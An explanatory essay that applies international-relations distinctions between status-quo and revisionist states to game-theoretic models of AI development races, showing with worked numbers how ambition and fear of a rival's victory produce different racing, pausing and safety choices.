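# AI race models when competitors want to overturn the status quo

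## Race models, the status quo and revisionist players

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of rivals, usually companies or states, who each try to build a powerful AI technology first. The winner takes a prize. Each player can move faster by giving up some safety, but this raises the risk of a disaster, such as humans losing control of the technology, that would harm the winner as well as the losers. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use these models to work out when rivals will cut safety to get ahead and when they will restrain themselves.

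A player that races only because it fears a rival's victory has a reason to stop if the rival stops, but one that races to gain something it does not already have may continue anyway. International relations scholars call the second kind of player revisionist, and have debated for decades how common such players are and how to recognise them.

### What a race model contains

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a typical recent race model. Two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate below full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a risk that tends to grow with the leader's distance above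 the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which a leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

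*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attributes a large part of the danger in its model of an AI race to what winning is worth to the players. Laboratories in the model hurry for two reasons: each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds, and each wants to win a contest for commercial leadership. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months. If full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. These shares depend on which of the two reasons is removed first (averaged over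 both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 percent), and the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates.

Because Gan's model represents the prize as a single quantity, a laboratory that hopes to win it behaves exactly like one that fears a rival will. Other models state the motive more explicitly, and it is usually fear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies that put relative capability above absolute safety, because domination by an opponent seems immediate and alignment failure seems remote. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, with the United States and China as players. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes that the game is a prisoner's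 dilemma and argues that states prefer to cooperate, and would race only if they believed others would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives more weight to the prize. It finds a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though the expected result is negative, because a winner-takes-all contest reduces the value of waiting.

### Status-quo and revisionist states

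The status quo is the present distribution of power and benefits, which in a race lasts until someone builds the decisive technology. Later writers have either adopted or attacked the distinction that Schweller (1994) drew in *Bandwagoning for Profit* between states that accept the status quo and states that do not. Schweller was responding to a debate over whether states usually balance, joining the weaker side against a rising power, or bandwagon, joining the stronger. Both camps assumed that states choose allies for security. Schweller argued that states balance to avoid losses but bandwagon in the hope of gain, even when nothing threatens them. For example, Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg joined Napoleon to gain land at the expense of smaller German states. Hungary received parts of Czechoslovakia from Hitler in 1938 and 1939 and aligned its foreign policy with his.

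From this Schweller derived his definitions. Status-quo powers want to keep what they have, and for them the gains from expanding beyond the needs of security are smaller than the costs of war. For revisionist powers those gains exceed the costs, and they will use force to get them. He placed all states on one line. Let x be the cost a state would pay to extend what it values, and y the cost it would pay to defend what it already has; its position is x − y. Four animals mark the stretches of the line:

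- Lions pay a high price to protect their possessions and a small one to add to them. They are typically satisfied great powers.
- Lambs pay little for either purpose, and often appease or follow the strong.
- Jackals pay dearly to defend what they own and still more to enlarge it. Having something to lose, they avoid risk and trail a stronger predator for scraps.
- Wolves covet far more than they possess and accept gambles that could destroy them. Schweller quotes Hitler's words to his commanders in August 1939: "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain."

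Jackals have limited aims, so a settlement that gives them a sphere of influence or a share of the spoils can satisfy them, but Schweller's wolves have unlimited aims and want the world or a large part of it.

Placing states on a single line has drawbacks. Subtraction hides how much is at stake for each state, so a lamb that cares little about anything and a jackal that cares intensely about both keeping and gaining can end up close together. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, object that the line doesn't show what a revisionist is dissatisfied with. They separate the distribution of military power from the rest of the international order, meaning its rules, institutions and allocation of other goods. A state content with both is a status-quo actor. A reformist accepts the distribution of power but wants different rules, a positionalist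 accepts the rules but wants more power, and a revolutionary state wants to overturn both. On this view even a dominant power can be revisionist, as observers said of the United States under George W. Bush, which sought both to preserve American primacy and to rewrite parts of the order. This is a useful correction to the many theories that cast the leading power as the defender of the status quo almost by definition, a habit that the international relations blog Duck of Minerva attributes to the field being centred on the United States. The leader in an AI race may also want to change the world as much as its pursuer does.

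Zhang reports a classification by DiCicco and Sanchez that distinguishes revisionist preferences from a revisionist strategy and from a revisionist tendency or role. The relevant category for race models is preferences. A revisionist player values winning well above the status quo, so it may race even against a rival that is sure to hold back. A status-quo player gains little from winning, so if it races, it does so because it fears losing.

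### The security dilemma

Fear alone can produce a good deal of racing. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that it might expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. The rivalry could escalate even if neither side wanted the other's territory. Jervis expected the dilemma to ease when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of superintelligence,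 AI far beyond human ability, could create an intense security dilemma.

Jervis gives several reasons why even a state content with the status quo may expand. A country that depends on imports may try to control the sources of those imports in case of war. Japan expanded into China and Southeast Asia partly for this reason. States also seek buffer zones, and then further zones to protect the first ones; the British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that the gateways of India "are getting further and further away from India". A government that trusts its rival today also cannot know who will govern that rival in ten years.

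Conduct is therefore poor evidence of motive, and statesmen have misread it in both directions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a would-be aggressor had cause to fear the new NATO alliance, which made any objection to it proof of guilt. In the 1930s the British, anxious to avoid the mistakes they thought had led to the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In an AI race, a laboratory or government that speeds up may likewise be frightened or ambitious. Observers could tell the two apart if a rival were certain to hold back, now and later, because only the frightened player would then stop, but this hardly ever happens.

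Two branches of realism, which explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and safety with no government above them, avoid the difficulty by giving every state the same disposition. Both assume that states want above all to survive. Defensive realists, following Kenneth Waltz, conclude that states should mainly guard their positions. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) summarises their argument that a state that seeks too much power provokes a coalition against it, so states have few good reasons to attack. Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, think that gaining power is the surest way to be safe and that aggression succeeds often enough to be worth trying. Mearsheimer has cited a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the side that started the war won 39. Defensive realism therefore treats all states as security seekers and offensive realism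 treats them all as expansionists, although they expand for the sake of security.

Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which is hard to explain with a theory that assumes states are cautious. According to Mearsheimer, Waltz attributed such behaviour to folly, which a separate theory of domestic politics would have to explain. Schweller attributed it to states wanting more than they had. He accused contemporary realism of a status-quo bias, and later argued, in 1996, that states seeking only security would have no reason to fight one another. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, because the reassurance that a frightened rival needs may encourage a rival that wants more.

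### Four outcomes and three games

In a footnote, Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It concludes that building is better on balance. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentions the fourth case, in which neither side builds, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

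AI race models also differ on whether the status quo is a possible outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists three outcomes for a player, none of which is the status quo: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. In the best-known early model, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, somebody always wins the race. But *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds.

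Such models are easier to compare if every outcome is measured from the status quo, which has the value 0. Let G be what a player gains if it wins safely, L what it loses if a rival wins safely, and D what it loses in a shared disaster. Let p be the disaster risk, the probability that a player who builds the technology in a hurry causes that disaster. The forum post sets G equal to L and relaxes this only in an extended version. Treating G and L as separate from the start lets the hope of winning and the fear of losing vary independently, much as Schweller's x and y do before he subtracts one from the other.

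Two players each choose between racing and holding back. Suppose that a player who races alone is sure to finish first, that two racers have equal chances, and that p is the same whether one player races or both do. Each player faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a player | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| It races alone | (1 − p)G − pD |
| It holds back alone | −(1 − p)L − pD |
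| Both race | (1 − p)(G − L)/2 − pD |

Holding back reduces a player's risk of disaster only if its rival also holds back, because the rival's haste endangers everyone.

The order in which a player ranks the four outcomes determines the game. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, players rank mutual restraint first, then racing alone, a mutual race, and holding back alone. Each side holds back if it expects the other to, and the only reason to race is defensive. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone ranks first and mutual restraint second, with the other two unchanged. Each side races whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. As Jervis describes it, players in a prisoner's dilemma have an offensive incentive to defect as well as the defensive one. In deadlock, a player ranks racing alone first, a mutual race second, mutual restraint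 third and holding back alone last. Two such players race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint.

The order of outcomes could be different if disaster were much likelier when both sides raced than when only one did. A mutual race could then become the worst outcome, and the game would become chicken, in which each side tries to make the other give way. This can't happen if p is constant, meaning it is the same whether one side races or both do.

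As an invented example, let L be 10, D be 100 and p be 10 percent. A shared disaster is then ten times as bad as a rival's safe victory, and one hurried project in ten ends in disaster. That risk is low compared with recent work. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers, and Gan's cases for a full-speed race range from 25 to 75 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more.

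Three players share these numbers, including the losses from defeat and disaster, and differ only in G, their gain from winning. G is 1 for the status-quo player, 20 for the moderate revisionist and 50 for the strong revisionist. Roussel and colleagues express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the gain from a safe win. That multiple is 100 for the status-quo player, 5 for the moderate revisionist and 2 for the strong revisionist. In Schweller's terms, the first player resembles a lion and the second a jackal. The third is close to a wolf, although a true wolf would also care little about the loss of 100 from disaster.

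## Models in which someone always wins the race

In many AI race models, someone always builds the technology, and the race ends in either a safe victory or a disaster. A player in such a model compares its own victory with a rival's, and a larger gain from winning (G) widens the difference between them in the same way as a larger loss from losing (L). G and L therefore combine into one number, and a player's choices don't show which of the two motivates it.

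### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The disaster risk p, which was fixed in the two-player game above, now depends on the winner's choice of s.

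A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same e. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain far more by skimping on precautions when µ is small.

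In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the AI research of their time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams have no information to set them apart, they all choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

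- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected benefit is εse/µ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of ruining its own success. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Enmity e and the number of teams n enter this formula only as a product, so doubling the number of teams has the same effect on the probability of disaster as doubling the enmity between them.

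The other two versions give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to compensate and strong teams can be somewhat cautious. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses safety level s = x/(1 + e), or full safety if that is more than 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by cutting enough safety to overtake it, so a close race is very dangerous. The version in which teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, is always the safest of the three.

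### Ambition and fear in one number

Armstrong and colleagues take e as given, but it follows from the three quantities G, L and D. Measured from the status quo, a player's own safe win is worth G, a rival's safe win −L and a disaster −D. Adding D to each value and then dividing by G + D turns them into 1, (D − L)/(G + D) and 0. A change of zero point and unit affects no decision, so these are the same preferences on the scale that the model uses. The middle value must equal 1 − e, and therefore

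e = (G + L)/(G + D).

The numerator is how much a player prefers its own win to its rival's, and the denominator is how much it prefers its own win to a disaster. On this scale the status quo would be worth D/(G + D), but nobody receives it, so its value doesn't affect the model.

The three example players all have an L of 10 and a D of 100, and their enmities are about 0.11, 0.25 and 0.40. The table shows the probability of disaster when two players of the same kind race each other and µ is 0.2. At this value, corner-cutting can count five times as much as capability.

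| Two players of this kind | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo player (G = 1) | 0.11 | 8% | 88% | 45% |
| Moderate revisionist (G = 20) | 0.25 | 60% | 89% | 73% |
| Strong revisionist (G = 50) | 0.40 | 75% | 90% | 83% |

Ambition multiplies the danger when nobody knows any team's capability. It makes almost no difference when each team knows only its own, because at such a low µ even the most capable team keeps less than a fifth of full safety, whatever its ambition.

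A player with no ambition to overturn the status quo can behave just like the moderate revisionist. Suppose a player gains only 1 from winning, as the status-quo player does, but loses 24.25 instead of 10 if a rival wins. Its enmity is 25.25/101, or 0.25, the same as the moderate revisionist's. The two choose the same safety in every version of the model and run the same risk of disaster. An observer who knew the model and all its other parameters could not tell from their behavior which player was driven by fear of a rival's victory and which by ambition.

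Yet frightened players and moderate revisionists would respond differently to the same policy. Suppose that nobody knows any capability and that a credible guarantee cuts L to zero, so that neither player would suffer from the other's safe victory. Enmity between two frightened players falls to 0.01, and they take full precautions. Between two moderate revisionists it falls only to 0.17, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If G, the gain from victory, is cut to zero instead, the revisionists take full precautions, while the frightened players still run a 59 percent risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. All of these may lower e, but a policymaker who knows only e cannot tell which will lower it most.

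Ambition can raise enmity only up to a limit, while fear can raise it further. As G grows, the numerator and the denominator grow together, so e approaches 1 but never reaches it as long as L is smaller than D. However much such a player wants to win, it still prefers a rival's safe success to a disaster. Enmity exceeds 1 only if L exceeds D, which means the player prefers a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but set them aside as "beyond the scope of the current paper". For such teams, a larger prize lowers e, because their own haste puts more at risk.

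Schweller's wolf, which has nothing to lose, is the extreme case. If L and D are both close to zero, e is close to 1 whatever the size of the prize, because the wolf is equally well off after a rival's victory or a disaster. Two wolves who knew nothing of their capabilities would run a 90 percent risk at the same µ, even if neither valued the prize highly.

### Luck and secrecy

In the original model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same three payoffs but adds luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is how decisive a small lead is. At m = 5 a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and at m = 50 it gives more than 99 percent. Armstrong and colleagues'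 model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut their precautions. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four past races, one for each combination of open or secret capabilities and a small or large gap, but these are too few to test it. In one of them, in the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the United States thought it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles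 and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources of enmity. First, states may already be rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing the race badly damages a state's security, which is not true of a new fighter jet. Both sources concern how bad it is to lose (L). A state that wanted only the gains from winning would cut its precautions just as far, but Emery-Xu and colleagues do not discuss this third source of enmity.

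One extension lets the two states differ in how much they mind a disaster, but not in what they want from winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The analogy is loose, but the mechanism does not depend on regime type. A reckless player leads a cautious rival to take fewer precautions, so one revisionist may be enough to make a cautious rival dangerous.

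Every state in this model takes part in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the option of staying out to later work, noting that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme.

### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to including the status quo. In this draft paper, two players race over many periods. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up one level each period. A player can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Below level 3, a player runs a high risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a lower risk if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work.

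The winner receives 0, the loser −e, and both receive −1 in a disaster. If the race goes on forever, each receives −q, where q lies between 0 and e. In terms of gains and losses from the status quo, e is the same enmity as before and q is G/(G + D). The two motives give different values of q, 0.17 for the moderate revisionist and 0.01 for the frightened player with identical enmity.

But q has no effect on the results. Sooner or later somebody reaches level 3, where deploying at once secures a payoff of 0 and waiting forever is worth only −q. That player deploys, and everyone knows in advance that it will, so players who do nothing are only waiting for someone to win. Requiring q to be positive also excludes anyone who would rather the technology went unbuilt than build it safely themselves.

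The model still explains when players should wait. Consider two players tied at level 2. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of getting it first, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. One of them could instead deploy a less powerful version now. Let δ be the probability that this attempt causes a disaster and r the probability that it settles the race, by victory or by disaster. The attempt changes the player's expected payoff by re/2 − δ, so waiting is at least as good as long as er is no more than 2δ.

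Stafford and colleagues' second proposition builds on this comparison. It holds when the cautious deployment is safe enough, the risk of the bolder one is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. If er is at most 2δ, nobody deploys before the technology is safe, so there is no risk. If er is somewhat higher, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the player who is behind waits, but once it catches up both deploy. Above a further threshold, the gap becomes more dangerous than the tie, because the laggard no longer accepts defeat. It deploys its primitive version at high risk, although it would have chosen something safer if it were level with its rival. Stafford and colleagues compare such "frustrated laggards" to runners who are too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by taking a short cut.

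In one of Stafford and colleagues' charts, δ is 1 percent and the model's other assumptions limit r to between 0.11 and 0.15. With those numbers, two status-quo players would wait for the safe technology and never cause a disaster. Two moderate revisionists would not wait, and neither would two frightened players with an L of 24.25. These results are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues select the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there are several.

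Their first proposition concerns risk compensation, the tendity to take more chances when each chance becomes safer. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one player leads. If the most powerful version available to each player carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while that lead lasts. If researchers bring the risk below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall probability of disaster rises. When enmity is higher, players give up dangerous versions only at higher levels of risk. Safety improvements are then less likely to backfire, because the players would have deployed dangerous versions anyway. Safety research may therefore reduce risk more reliably in a race between bitter or greedy rivals than between mild ones.

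In an extension, Stafford and colleagues remove the risk-free third level, so that deploying the most powerful version available is always dangerous, and find largely similar results. This is the setting where q ought to matter. If a player's rival will never deploy, the player gambles only if the chance of disaster is below q, which is 1 percent for the status-quo player, 17 percent for the moderate revisionist and 33 percent for the strong one. However, the results in the main text concern knowledge gaps and risk compensation, not whether both players might wait forever. Stafford and colleagues remark that what they call enmity equally measures how desperate a player is to win, which is a fair description because the number mixes two motives.

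### Fast or slow

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which two countries each make a single choice between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

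If its rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. If its rival stays on the baseline programme, accelerating raises the country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it does not, each country prefers the baseline programme as long as the other stays on it, and the problem becomes whether each can trust the other to do so.

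The difference A − B equals G + L. Let c be 10, roughly the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of losing 100 in a disaster, and let x be 0.1. Accelerating against a slow rival is then worth 4.4 to the status-quo player, 12 to the moderate revisionist and 24 to the strong one. Only the status-quo player's figure is below c, so only that player can settle for going slowly. A player that gained 1 from victory and lost 29 from defeat would also find acceleration worth 12, and would face the same dilemma as the moderate revisionist. Going slowly does not preserve the status quo, because AGI still arrives and one country still comes second. One possible extension of the model that Abraham and colleagues list is a version in which AGI might never emerge.

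*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, with the race already under way and each side deciding when to deploy. Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to whoever comes second, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the harm from a disaster, and I the cost of deploying. The first to deploy expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them, and going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

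The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike keeps the status quo, worth about 0, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first. A shared disaster deters only those who can avoid it by waiting. The cancellation also depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that hurries makes its own victory less safe, so the size of the disaster still has some deterrent effect.

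If a player believes that it is more careful than its rival, D returns to the calculation as a reason to race. The value of going first rises by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With D at 100, a player that rates its own AI 90 percent safe and its rival's 80 percent safe sees an extra 10 in value from going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this a "saviour premium" and finds this attitude in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Such a player may race even if it wants no prize and fears no conquest, and an observer could not distinguish this motive from ambition either.

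In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. A country that pauses alone reduces its own capability but not its rival's, so it becomes less secure whatever the value of ψ. If both countries could pause together, the decision would depend on ψ. Giving up equal amounts of capability makes a country more secure if ψ is above 1, as it is for a frightened country, and less secure if ψ is below 1. The paper's prisoner's dilemma arises because each country decides alone.

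Some remedies work in these models whatever the competitors' motives, because they shrink the gap between first and second place. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prize needed to justify deploying first grows without limit as the loser's share S approaches one half. For companies, Gan similarly finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less, since its competitors slow down only partially.

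### A moratorium with a winner

Roussel and colleagues ask when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while pausing carries no such risk. If both states pause, one of them still wins, so a state's payoff is P + (1 − P)(1 − W), where P is its chance of finishing first and W is the winner's advantage, the amount by which second place is worse than first. The payoff from a catastrophe is −C.

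Each state's chance of winning depends on both states' capabilities and choices, and on technological uncertainty, σ, which represents the role of luck. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Two evenly matched states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time at that value of σ.

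Let W be 1, so that second place is worth nothing. If its rival pauses, a state expects a payoff of 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. These payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6, and above that value each state pauses if it expects the other to. If its rival races, a state expects 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and about 0.18 − 0.12C from pausing. A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing alone is therefore better than racing only if C is above about 8.9.

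The same comparisons give general thresholds. With s for the safety of a racing state (0.85) and B for (1 − s)/σ, a state pauses against a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if the other does. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, which requires one state to be ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

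Both thresholds depend on enmity alone, which on this scale is W/(1 + C). For evenly matched states with σ at 0.1, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if its e is below 0.39, and pauses even against a racing one if its e is below 0.10. The status-quo player, at 0.11, and the moderate revisionist, at 0.25, both belong in Trust. The strong revisionist, at 0.40, races regardless. (Their values of C on this scale are 8.2, 3 and 1.5. The multiples of 100, 5 and 2 given earlier count from the status quo, whereas setting W at 1 puts the zero at a rival's victory.)

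Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C, but each threshold describes one state's reply to the other, so the thresholds also apply to an unequal pair. Suppose the status-quo player faces the strong revisionist, which always races. If the two are evenly matched, the status-quo player narrowly prefers to race as well. With a slight lead, enough to give it a 54 percent chance in an even contest, it would pause, and the revisionist would then win about four times in five. A cautious leader in this model may therefore let a reckless rival overtake it only because racing would make catastrophe a little more likely.

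Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, so it is reasonable to assume that someone eventually finishes. A ban that prevented the technology from being built would be a different proposal. Relative to the status quo, a perfectly safe race between equals is worth (G − L)/2, which is −4.5 for the status-quo player, about −12 for the frightened player with an L of 24.25, 5 for the moderate revisionist and 20 for the strong one. The first two would choose the ban over even the safest race, and both revisionists would refuse it.

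## Models in which both sides can hold back

Ambition and fear lead to different behaviour in models where both sides can choose not to build the technology. A player whose rival holds back chooses between winning and keeping the status quo. It cannot lose, so only ambition gives it a reason to race.

### Restrained rivals and racing rivals

In the two-player game set out earlier, each player gets 0 if both hold back. If only one races, it expects (1 − p)G − pD and the other expects −(1 − p)L − pD. If both race, each expects (1 − p)(G − L)/2 − pD.

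A player that is sure its rival will hold back compares racing alone with 0. Racing pays only if (1 − p)G is greater than pD, which means

p < G/(G + D).

The loss from defeat, L, does not appear in this threshold. So a government might expect a rival's victory to mean conquest and still have no reason to race if it knows the rival will not try to win. The threshold is the same quantity as q in Stafford and colleagues' model, where it had no effect because somebody always deployed in the end.

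If the rival is sure to race, the risk of disaster is the same whatever the player does, so D cancels. Racing is then better than holding back by (1 − p)(G + L)/2, which is positive for anyone who prefers winning to losing. G and L count equally, as they do in models where someone always wins, because the player can't keep the status quo and has only victory and defeat to compare.

One further comparison separates the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. A player prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint if

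p < (G − L)/(G − L + 2D),

which is possible only if G is greater than L. A player that would lose more from defeat than it would gain from victory never prefers an even race to the status quo, however safe the technology is.

### One level of risk, three games

The three example players all have L = 10 and D = 100, but they gain different amounts from winning. At a disaster risk of 10 percent, each therefore plays a different game.

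| Player | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Game between two such players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo player (G = 1) | 0 | −9.1 | −19 | −14.05 | Assurance game |
| Moderate revisionist (G = 20) | 0 | 8 | −19 | −5.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Strong revisionist (G = 50) | 0 | 35 | −19 | 8 | Deadlock |

The status-quo player would be worse off racing against a rival that holds back, so it races only if it expects the rival to race. The moderate revisionist gains by racing alone, but it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The strong revisionist prefers even a mutual race to the status quo, so it would refuse a ban even if it were perfectly enforced on both sides.

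The frightened player, who gains 1 from victory and loses 24.25 from defeat, has the same enmity as the moderate revisionist, and the two behave identically in every version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. They behave differently when both sides can hold back. Against a rival that holds back, the frightened player expects −9.1 from racing, the same as the status-quo player, and so holds back too, whereas the moderate revisionist expects 8 and races. Raising the frightened player's L to 1,000 would make it far more suspicious of its rival, but would not give it a reason to race against one it fully trusted.

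The game also depends on the disaster risk.

| Player | Deadlock if p is | Prisoner's dilemma if p is | Assurance game if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo player | never | below 1% | above 1% |
| Moderate revisionist | below 4.8% | 4.8% to 16.7% | above 16.7% |
| Strong revisionist | below 16.7% | 16.7% to 33.3% | above 33.3% |

A high enough shared risk therefore gives even revisionists a reason to hold back. At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the moderate revisionist still gains 2 by racing alone. At 25 percent, the lowest risk Gan considers for a full-speed race, it would lose 10. The strong revisionist would still gain 12.5 at 25 percent, and would lose by racing alone only if the risk passed one third. Once the risk is high enough to deter it, each revisionist acts like the status-quo player at 10 percent, holding back only if it expects its rival to do the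 same.

Removing the fear of defeat can make ambitious players less willing to agree on restraint. Suppose that p is 8 percent and two moderate revisionists face each other. A mutual race is worth −3.4 to each, so both have some reason to negotiate. If a credible guarantee cuts L to zero, the mutual race is worth 1.2 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes deadlock, because the race is less frightening and victory is still as attractive. Two frightened players given the same guarantee would still prefer mutual restraint.

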